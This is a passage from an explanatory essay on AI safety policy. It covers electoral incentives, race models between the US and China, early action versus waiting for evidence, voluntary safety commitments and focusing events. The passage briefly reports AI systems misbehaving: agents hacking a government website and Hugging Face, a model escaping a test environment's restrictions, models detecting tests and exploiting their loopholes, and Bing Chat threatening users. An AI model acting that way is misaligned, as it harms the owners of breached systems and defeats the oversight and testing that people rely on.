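In the August survey on data centres, researchers tried to address this by accounting for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. People who opposed data centres were still more likely to favour Democratic candidates. That is better evidence than a list of winners, but it can't show whether data centres changed anyone's vote, because some people may have chosen a candidate first and then adopted that candidate's view. In the CBS exit poll, most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, which suggests that party loyalty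 remained strong.

However, Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Alternatively, candidates in difficult races may have been more willing to try a new message.

Primaries are a better test in one respect, because all the candidates belong to the same party, so a national swing between parties can't decide the result. Bores lost his primary with $15 million of help from Public First. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly won hers in North Carolina with more than $1.6 million from a Public First group. Two races are too few to support a conclusion.

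The election does show that a politician can write a strict AI law, face opposition from the industry and still reach Congress. It may also change what politicians believe about voters, even if they misread the results. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Joe Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money. If legislators used to underestimate support for prevention, as the research on natural disasters suggests, this change in beliefs could make them more willing to act.

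But the election did not test whether voters reward prevention that works. Rutinel could point to a state law and other candidates could promise one, and voters could judge the law and the promises without knowing whether either would prevent a disaster. Healy and Malhotra, by contrast, studied money that presidents had already spent, much of it on projects that voters may never have noticed. A politician who wants credit for AI safety therefore has more reason to pass a law that voters notice than to fund the inspectors who would enforce it.

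## How does rivalry between countries change the incentive to be careful?

A country's inspectors can't enter laboratories abroad, so a national law on AI does little about models that foreign companies build. Legislators considering strict rules therefore have to guess what rival governments will do and whether their own country's restraint would make anyone safer.

Economists call safety from a global catastrophe a public good, because a country that lowers the risk makes every other country safer too, including those that did nothing. Suppose ten countries could each take a precaution that costs 3 and saves each of the ten countries 1 in expected damage. Each precaution is worth 10 to the world, but the country that pays for it gets back only 1, so none takes it.

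Rivalry weakens the incentive to be careful. A country that slows down its AI companies loses some of the benefits of AI for a while, and it may also give a rival an economic or military lead.

### A game with two countries

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. If only one races, it gains a lead worth 10, and the other loses 10. If they make the same choice, neither gets ahead. Each racer adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would do 500 in damage to each country, so each racer adds 0.01 × 500, or 5, to each country's expected damage. The table shows one country's expected outcome, first with catastrophe damage of 500 and then with 1,500.

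| Cost of catastrophe to each country | This country's choice | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Hold back | 0 | −15 |
| 500 | Race | 5 | −10 |
| 1,500 | Hold back | 0 | −25 |
| 1,500 | Race | −5 | −30 |

At a cost of 500, racing is better by 5 whatever the other country does. Both countries therefore race and end up at −10 each, when they could have had 0 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an unenforced promise to hold back wouldn't solve it, since each country would gain 5 by breaking the promise.

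At a cost of 1,500, the expected damage to a country that races is 15, which is more than the 10 it gains by racing. Holding back is then better by 5 whatever the other country does, so neither needs a treaty to give it a reason to hold back.

The switch happens at a loss of 1,000. Whether a government sees a dilemma therefore depends on its estimate of its own expected damage. The probability matters as much as the size of the loss, because a racer that adds three percentage points to the risk of losing 500 also causes an expected damage of 15. Experts' estimates of the probability differ by far more than a factor of three, so two governments that listen to different experts could disagree about whether they face a dilemma.

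If only one government believes the higher figure, it holds back while the other races. It ends up at −25 by its own estimate, while its rival thinks it has gained 5. A government that comes to fear a catastrophe therefore has a strong reason to convince its rival too, but the rival may suspect a trick to slow it down.

The game also assumes that the only benefit of racing is the lead. If each racer gained more than 10 from faster growth and better medicine, both countries would do better by racing than by holding back, at least when the loss from a catastrophe is 500.

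### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

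Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when µ is 1:

| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
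| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

These results are useful for comparing conditions, not for forecasting, because the model assumes that a winner who takes no precautions always causes a disaster. In the model, less hostility makes the race safer, as one would expect, but more information makes it more dangerous than if the teams knew nothing.

When every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, its safety level is 0.3 at an enmity of 1 and 0.6 at an enmity of 0.5. In a very close race, the winner takes almost no precautions. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't tell when a race is close, so they choose the same safety level in every race. In the table, that level is 0.5 at an enmity of 1 and full safety at an enmity of 0.5, though it would be close to zero if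 µ were very small.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With an enmity of 0.5 and no information, the chance of disaster is zero with two teams and 60% with five. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

The alarming figures depend on rivals who think losing the race is nearly as bad as a disaster. In the two-country game at a cost of 500, leading is 20 better than trailing and 510 better than a catastrophe, so enmity is only about 0.04 (20/510). At that level, with all capabilities known, the chance of disaster is still about 4%, which is a very large risk to take for so small a prize.

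*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model by having the winner share its gains. In the two-country game with damage of 500, a leader that had to give the other country 6 of the 10 it gained would keep only 4 from racing, less than the 5 it would lose in expected damage, so both countries would hold back. But each would have to trust the other to pay, and a military lead is hard to share.

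### Models in which rivals can respond

Teams in the 2013 model choose a safety level once, but governments can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continually adjust their speed, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a slower, fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits.

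When two firms are level, both pause if they are only slightly ahead of safety research, but race if they are far ahead of it. This is probably because each further step adds less danger, so a firm already running a large risk has less reason to stop. A higher risk, faster safety research and more patience all favour pausing, but firms may still race even when safety research almost keeps up with them.

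This supports the main lesson of the two-country game, that rivals hold back when they expect the danger to themselves to be large. But it casts doubt on the idea that ignorance is safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a finding by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms in such a race to keep a moderate pace. If restraint depends on seeing that the other side is also holding back, secrecy undermines it. This kind of race seems closer to the situation of the United States and China, which will deal with each other for decades, than a race with a single decision does.

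*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, competitors race no matter how large the catastrophe would be, because it would harm winner and loser alike.

A small change to the two-country game shows how this can happen. Suppose a single racer creates the whole one-percentage-point risk of catastrophe and a second racer adds nothing. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,500, a country whose rival is racing gets −25 if it holds back and −15 if it races. Racing would still be better by 10 if the loss were a million, because holding back wouldn't reduce the risk. If the rival holds back, though, the country does better by holding back too, so each country wants to do whatever it expects the other to do.

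To justify restraint, a government has to believe both that the risk is large and that its restraint would reduce it. Sometimes restraint would achieve little, as when a government withholds a model that can help people make biological weapons but a rival has already published a similar open-weight model.

Rivalry isn't the only reason to go too fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard* divides the incentive to race into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the prize for winning. A peace treaty would mainly address the last.

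### What the American government says

President Trump usually describes AI as a contest that the United States has to win. In September, he told a Los Angeles conference by telephone that the idea of AI taking over was a "hoax" and that AI's critics were helping people who want to stop it, possibly including China, according to Financial Express' *China has no guardrails*. Such suspicion makes it hard for rivals to share warnings. After meeting Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports.

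Trump sounded more flexible in a television interview in early November, saying he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States in "a deep second position". He also said, wrongly, that China has none. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) points out that Beijing has regulated AI for years, although some of its rules exist to make chatbots repeat the Communist Party's views.

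On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some "bad elements" that needed careful management. News outlets disagree about what kind of regulation he then said he opposed. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist regulation", while Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled* reports that he opposed "robust regulation". In the first version he rejects international control, and in the second he would also seem to reject strict laws at home.

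American officials have also urged other governments to regulate AI lightly. At a G20 gathering of commerce ministers and industry leaders in North Carolina on 1 September, the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, promoted the "Carolina Principles". Countries that sign agree not to write entirely new regulations for AI and to make rules only for "novel" situations, according to The Straits Times' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G-20 tech meeting*. If every country did this, none would fall behind a more lenient rival, but they would not have to be more careful. At home, the White House's accord with AI companies is voluntary.

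Kratsios said China had signed the principles, but he did not give reporters a copy. Two months later China announced plans for a comprehensive AI law, so either the principles are permissive or the Chinese government doesn't consider itself bound by them.

### What the Chinese government says

Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, announced on 3 November that the country would speed up comprehensive AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that China has no unified national law on AI yet. Planned safety standards would cover AI systems from development to use, and developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and security flaws, according to Báo Mới's Vietnamese report *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*. Companies would get a transition period, and the government would continue to encourage open AI models.

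It is hard to say when any of this will become law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that the national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026, but there was no official draft.

Chinese officials have also written about losing control of AI. A safety framework issued under the country's internet regulator in September 2024 said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later described such risks as a threat to human survival.

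The strongest statement appeared on 16 November 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the challenges of governing AI globally, says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. It adds that no single country can handle such risks.

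According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the passage as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Eleven days later, Qiushi published a shorter version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), that kept the passage, so it was unlikely to be a mistake.

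The essay blames unnamed countries for destroying trust through export controls and exclusive clubs, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down. It recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disaster relief and public health monitoring. Most of these would do little about AI catastrophes, though health monitoring could help detect an engineered epidemic.

China's position in the race may also affect how much danger it sees. Mint reports that engineers at leading Chinese laboratories think they are months or more behind the Americans, and that some consider an existential threat remote. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggests that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. If so, American test results might change Beijing's estimate of the risk more than another speech would.

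### The talks in autumn 2026

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI and an "incident line" for warnings about accidents. Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents or criminal hackers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. In the two-country game, such agreement could bring the countries' estimates of the damage closer together.

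Trump and Xi confirmed the incident channel at their Washington summit that week. In a November speech, Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Russian state news agency Sputnik covered the speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese state news agency described Xi's position more generally, as keeping AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

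KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump, back in Washington, announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would start.

None of these steps requires either country to slow down. An incident line wouldn't make either side fall behind in the race, so even two countries in a prisoner's dilemma should agree to one. The talks are therefore weak evidence that either government now thinks restraint is worth the risk of falling behind. They could still prevent a war over an accident that one side mistakes for an attack.

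### Is falling behind the greater danger?

The case for staying ahead is strongest if a lead in AI could become permanent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes (Lim 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). A dictatorship that used advanced AI to entrench its power over the whole world could itself permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. For anyone who expects this, an enmity close to 1 reflects a considered judgement rather than hatred.

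The leading country also has more influence over the rules. Bessent said in May that he didn't think China would be discussing AI with the United States if China were ahead, and that America would spread its own practices and values, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If the leading country stops, the follower may build the same technology a few months later with less care. On this view, a lead gives the more careful country time for precautions, as it does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

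The argument for care despite rivalry is that an accident would hurt both countries, whoever caused it. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". Companies in both countries have had trouble containing their models. OpenAI's agents hacked into an Australian government website, among others, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around the restrictions of a British testing environment.

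This reply doesn't show that one country should stop alone, since its rival could still cause the accident. But the fear of falling behind doesn't always justify racing. Suppose that falling behind means a loss of 30, a lead is still worth only 10, each racer again adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe means a loss of 1,500. If its rival races, a country gets −30 by racing and −45 by holding back, so it races. If its rival holds back, it gets −5 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it holds back. Such a country races only because it expects its rival to, and it would be better off if both agreed to hold back and could verify that the other did.

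Trying to extend the lead can also make an agreement harder to reach. American restrictions on advanced chips probably help keep China behind, but they are also one of the main grievances in the Qiushi essay. In the 2013 model, a leader that doubles its lead but also doubles the enmity is no safer than before.

The larger a country's lead, the less it risks by slowing down a little, though Trump treats the United States' lead as a reason not to slow down. If the country is a year ahead, as he says, testing a new model for an extra month would use up a twelfth of its lead, compared with a third if it is only three months ahead.

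## When is it better to act early than to wait for evidence?

An extra month of testing may find nothing, and any other precaution against an AI catastrophe may also turn out to be unnecessary. This is the "evidence dilemma" again. Rules made early may be needless or wrong, but if governments wait for evidence, the harm may happen first. Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy. The better choice depends on how damaging each error would be and how likely a government is to get a warning in time.

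### What waiting is worth

Suppose a $10 billion programme would prevent an AI disaster costing $10 trillion, but there is only a 1% chance that the danger is real. A government that acts now pays $10 billion either way. A government that waits pays nothing in the 99% of cases where there is no danger. In the remaining 1%, it either gets a warning in time and pays the $10 billion then, or gets no warning and suffers the full loss. If q is the chance of a warning in time, the expected cost of waiting, in billions of dollars, is:

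1% × [q × 10 + (1 − q) × 10,000]

| Chance of a warning in time (q) | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $5.1 billion | $10 billion |
| 90% | $10.1 billion | $10 billion |
| 80% | $20.1 billion | $10 billion |
| 50% | $50.1 billion | $10 billion |

As a rule of thumb, waiting is better only if the chance of missing the warning is smaller than the cost of acting divided by the expected damage. Here that is $10 billion divided by $100 billion, or 10%, so q, the chance of catching the warning, has to be above about 90%.

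The answer therefore also depends on the probability of the danger. At 0.1%, waiting is better if there is any chance of a warning. At 10%, waiting is better only if q is above 99%. Experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe cover at least that range, so two governments could agree about everything else and still make opposite choices.

A 90% chance of a warning "in time" is hard to achieve, because someone has to notice the danger, the government has to believe it and respond, and the response has to take effect before the disaster. Political institutions move slowly, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

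### If late action costs more or works less well

The example assumes that the programme costs the same and works as well after a warning as before it. If it cost ten times as much after a warning, or $100 billion, the break-even value of q would rise from 90% to just 91%, because the government would pay that sum only if the danger were real.

The effectiveness of late action matters far more. If the late programme prevented only half the loss, waiting would cost about $50 billion even if a warning were certain, so the government should act now. Waiting can be the better choice only if late action would prevent at least 90% of the loss. Late action is unlikely to be that effective if the danger comes from an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

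LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for American lawmakers, also describes prevention as more valuable when harm is irreversible or arrives quickly, as in a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Responding afterwards lets society learn from the harm and adjust its rules, which is more useful when the damage is slow, as with a biased loan system.

Early action can also work badly, since nobody yet knows exactly what the danger will look like. Suppose a programme that starts now would prevent only half the loss, while one designed after a warning would prevent all of it. If the government could never change the early programme, acting now would cost $10 billion for the programme plus $50 billion in remaining expected damage, or $60 billion in total. Waiting would then be better if q were above about 40%.

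But if the government could correct the early programme after a warning for another $10 billion, acting now would be better unless q was above 80%. A government that is unsure what rule to write therefore has good reason to write one it can easily revise.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. A disaster would damage the sectors using the new technology, and some of them couldn't switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities.

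Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it more likely that the technology is safe. In the model's main numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

A sector should adopt the new technology once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss from a disaster. In the example, half the sectors that adopt can't switch back, and the yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Output grows by 2% a year with the old technology and 2.6% with the new one.

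After 20 years without a disaster, the new technology produces about 13% more than the old. Under the model's formula, the expected loss from using it for another year is then about 11% of the old technology's output in the safest sector and 78% in the most dangerous. The safest sector should therefore have adopted it by then, while the most dangerous should keep waiting. Full adoption takes about 40 years.

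The case for adopting the new technology slowly depends on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back, the optimal choice in the model would be to adopt it as soon as it was more productive, because everyone could drop it when the disaster came.

A better technology can justify adopting it more slowly. With growth of 3.8% instead of 2.6%, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because the possible damage also grows faster and most of the benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay loses only a small part of them. The model discounts the future at 4% a year, so a ten-year delay loses 13% of the technology's total value at the lower growth rate but only 2% at the higher one. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, however, faster growth favours faster adoption.

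The figures of 40 and 60 years are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk, to allow for lesser disasters. Carpenter and colleagues ask how a government would estimate the damages in such a model before any had happened. Almost a billion people were already using general-purpose AI by early 2026, so no government can start from zero use.

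The model also assumes that information arrives over time, however few people use the technology. Years without harm are much less reassuring if AI becomes dangerous only above a certain level of capability, because ten safe years with weak systems are little evidence that strong ones are safe. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded on its tenth.

### The case against delay

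The $10 billion excludes the harm caused by delay. If the programme also held up medical advances that would have saved 1,000 people, its total cost would be $20 billion, valuing each life at $10 million. Waiting would then be better whenever q was above about 80%, rather than 90%.

Some benefits are lost because nobody makes the inventions that would have brought them. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

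Gans's main objection is that people often discover a technology's harms only by using it. Gans's model has two periods, and the more widely people use AI in the first, the more likely the government is to find out whether it is harmful.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period if everyone uses it, and there is a 35% chance that it also causes damage of 3 per period. The expected result for one period is 1 − 0.35 × 3, or −0.05, so a government that could learn nothing would keep AI out. The table shows the expected total over both periods, without discounting, when the government can learn.

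| Use of AI in the first period | Government can reverse it | Government can't reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 46% of full use | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Full use | 0.60 | −0.10 |

If the government can reverse the adoption of AI, full use is best, even though the government expects a small loss at first. Through full use, it learns for certain whether AI is harmful, and there is a 65% chance that it can keep the benefits. If adoption is irreversible, a limited trial is best. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* likewise recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

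This argument works well for the harms Gans mainly has in mind, such as misinformation and lost jobs, where early damage is limited and people can respond to it. It is much weaker for a danger whose first visible sign might be the catastrophe itself. For example, a trial of a model that can design a pathogen is useful only if the pathogen can't escape the trial site.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, propose a cap on how far a company can scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives from both use and the passage of time. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how much of the harm the company would bear.

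In the model, a company that ignores part of the harm will usually go as fast as the cap allows. If it goes slower, it has probably seen bad news or expects to learn something soon, and society gains from its caution. The regulator still needs to know enough to set the cap. The model also has only one company, so it leaves out rivals that might overtake that company.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

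In September 2024, Californians were arguing over SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines.

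Their best point is that a law based on a poor understanding of the danger may do more harm than good. They noted, for instance, that American and European rules applied to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, without solid evidence for the thresholds chosen. A government that entrenches the wrong rule is like the one in the example that could never correct its early programme.

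*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect harms that are unprecedented or hard to measure. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. Casper and colleagues also complained that the statement did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors.

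Those ties are a reason to read the statement carefully, but they don't make it wrong. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect, because there was strong evidence by the mid-1960s that smoking causes cancer, whereas nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. The tobacco case shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, not that the demand is unreasonable.

Casper and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that waiting doesn't produce evidence by itself, since companies control much of it. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so outside researchers could learn little from it.

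Whether to act before there is much evidence depends on the kind of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI, while process rules govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. On this view, even a crude threshold based on computing power is good enough for deciding who has to register a model, because a mistake only causes some unnecessary paperwork.

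The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted more transparency and a system for detecting dangers early, and said that a registry of capable models might help. Casper and colleagues objected mainly that the statement was too vague about what governments should require. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts historical comparisons, simulations and stress tests as evidence, as well as observed harm. This broader definition lets policy-makers consider unprecedented dangers, but it doesn't settle how much weight they should give a simulation when the proposed rule is very expensive.

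### Duties that generate evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such rules, and legislators have already adopted some of them. For example, developers would have to register their most advanced models, let outsiders assess the risks, report serious incidents and document how they would shut a model down. The law would also protect whistleblowers.

Record-keeping duties would also counter the secrecy that the threat of lawsuits encourages. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in court. If every developer had to keep records, courts could compare them, and a company that had looked for flaws less carefully than its competitors would be at a disadvantage.

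In the worked example, if q is 80%, the government should act now and pay $10 billion. If testing and reporting raised q to 95%, it could wait at an expected cost of $5.1 billion. It should therefore be willing to pay up to about $4.9 billion for that improvement, provided the programme would cost no more and work as well later.

It is uncertain whether testing can raise q that much. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous model may pass. A government that mistook a pass for proof of safety could be worse off than one with no test. Companies may also gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they supply, which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) calls information capture.

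Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible, which is plausible. But independent assessments take more time and money, and would burden small developers most.

### Commitments with a trigger

A government or company can also decide in advance what it will do if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous capability. People who disagree about whether or when AI will gain that capability may still agree on the response. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a "blueprint" that would match possible discoveries to policies. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, pointed out that this closely resembles the "if-then commitments" that some AI safety researchers were already promoting.

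In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, most of which were voluntary. In March of that year, one threshold in Anthropic's policy was a model's ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model reached a threshold, the company had to have stronger safeguards in place, and it had pledged to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough.

Anthropic dropped that pledge in the third version of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, people disagreed about whether such commitments had ever meant that a company would pause alone. The usual wording promised a delay "if needed"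 and didn't mention what rivals were doing.

This is one company's decision, but it shows how weak a voluntary trigger can be when honoring it would mean falling behind competitors. A legal trigger would also bind a company's domestic competitors, though not its foreign ones.

Someone also has to decide how sensitive the trigger should be. Suppose that in the worked example a lower threshold would raise the chance of catching a real danger in time from 90% to 95%, saving about $5 billion in expected costs. If it also set off the $10 billion programme in one out of five harmless cases, the false alarms would add about $2 billion in expected costs. The lower threshold would be worth using as long as it raised false alarms in fewer than about half of harmless cases.

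## Do warnings and near misses make governments act?

A legal trigger has to exist before the danger appears. Without one, a government decides what to do only after an alarm, so its policy depends on what people find alarming and how long they stay alarmed. The United States had several AI alarms between April and September 2026, which makes it the best case so far for studying their effects.

### Focusing events

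In political science, a "focusing event" is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a danger. Thomas Birkland, who developed the theory, described such events as harmful and closely linked in people's minds to a wider problem. They can open what John Kingdon called a "policy window", a short period when politicians will consider measures they would normally reject. In Kingdon's account, a window leads to a law only if people see a problem, somebody already has a solution ready, and the politics are favourable.

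A focusing event doesn't have to kill many people. Estimates of eventual deaths from radiation after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident are around 130 worldwide, yet Japan had stopped all its reactors by May 2012. Electricity prices rose by 37% over four years. The economist Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimate that as many as 4,500 more people died of cold because of the shutdown, which is far more than the estimated deaths from radiation.

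### Panic and neglect

Public health experts call a similar pattern in epidemic preparedness the cycle of panic and neglect. When an outbreak frightens people, governments spend more on preparing for the next one, then cut the budgets once people forget. This happened after SARS in the early 2000s, and hardly any country was ready for Covid-19.

Governments can start to neglect a danger sooner if it turns out to be smaller than people feared. After the 2009 H1N1 flu, parliaments criticised their governments for overreacting.

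Some of the rise and fall in spending is reasonable, because an incident is evidence of how often such incidents happen. Suppose officials think the yearly chance of a serious AI incident is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, which averages 5.5%. If an incident happens in the first year, 10% becomes ten times as likely as 1%, and the average rises to 9.2%. After ten more years without an incident, the average would still be 8.1%. Officials who had returned to their original budget by then would have discounted the incident much faster than the evidence justified.

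AI policy had already gone through a small cycle of this kind. Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that President Biden issued an order on AI oversight in 2023, and that a bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the US spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguards for it. Congress did little with the recommendation, and Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after returning to office.

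### When a disaster uses up what prevention needs

*Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) uses a model of climate policy to explain why a worse disaster may not bring more action. In the model, voters overreact to news of a disaster and think another is likely, which usually increases the demand for prevention. But the disaster also destroys output and leaves a lot to rebuild, so money, officials' time and political attention become scarcer.

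Suppose a prevention programme brings $1.20 in benefits for each dollar spent, while a dollar spent on anything else brings $1, so the government funds the programme. After a disaster, frightened voters value its benefits at $1.80 per dollar spent. If a dollar spent on rebuilding now brings $2, the government cuts the programme even though voters want it more than before. If rebuilding brings only $1.50, the government keeps the programme.

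Doubling a disaster's severity roughly doubles both effects, so severity alone doesn't determine which is stronger. Very severe disasters may still be more likely to crowd out prevention, because each further loss hurts more when a country is poorer, and people who already expect another disaster may gain little reassurance from a slightly lower chance of one.

Galanis and colleagues illustrate this with 1990, when eight major storms hit Western Europe in quick succession. Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark had by far the most unusual year compared with their own records. Over the next decade they passed fewer laws to limit climate change than 12 other Western European countries. Yet concern about global warming tended to grow most in the countries with the greatest damage. Galanis and colleagues acknowledge that, with only 16 countries, the example illustrates their point but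 doesn't test it. Counting laws also doesn't measure how strict they were.

By this reasoning, the AI incidents of 2026 were a good opportunity for prevention, because they attracted attention and left very little to rebuild, but Congress lacked time and agreement. Galanis and colleagues suggest that governments arrange disaster funds and insurance in advance so that rebuilding competes less with prevention, but doing so would not have helped here.

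### Mythos and the June order

The first alarm of the year was about a model's capabilities, before they had harmed anyone. In April, Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

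The Trump administration had tried to minimize AI regulation. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Mythos and other powerful models alarmed some federal officials and prompted the White House to back some safety measures.

Those measures became weaker as officials worked on them. An early draft would reportedly have made government review of new models compulsory. A later version gave the government up to 90 days with each model, but the White House called off the signing in May because Trump feared the order would erode American companies' lead over China. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, and only if the company agrees.

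The White House order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) gives firm instructions only to government agencies. It gave them 30 days to set up a clearing house for software flaws and 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The order also states that nothing in its section on new models authorises a compulsory licence to develop or release them.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the June order and a national security memorandum from the same week as a shift towards caution. That is fair if the comparison is with January 2025, when Trump told officials to end his predecessor's AI rules. But the order created no new duties for AI companies.

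In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. That same month, House members from both parties introduced two bills on advanced AI, but Congress passed neither before the next warning.

### Three weeks in September

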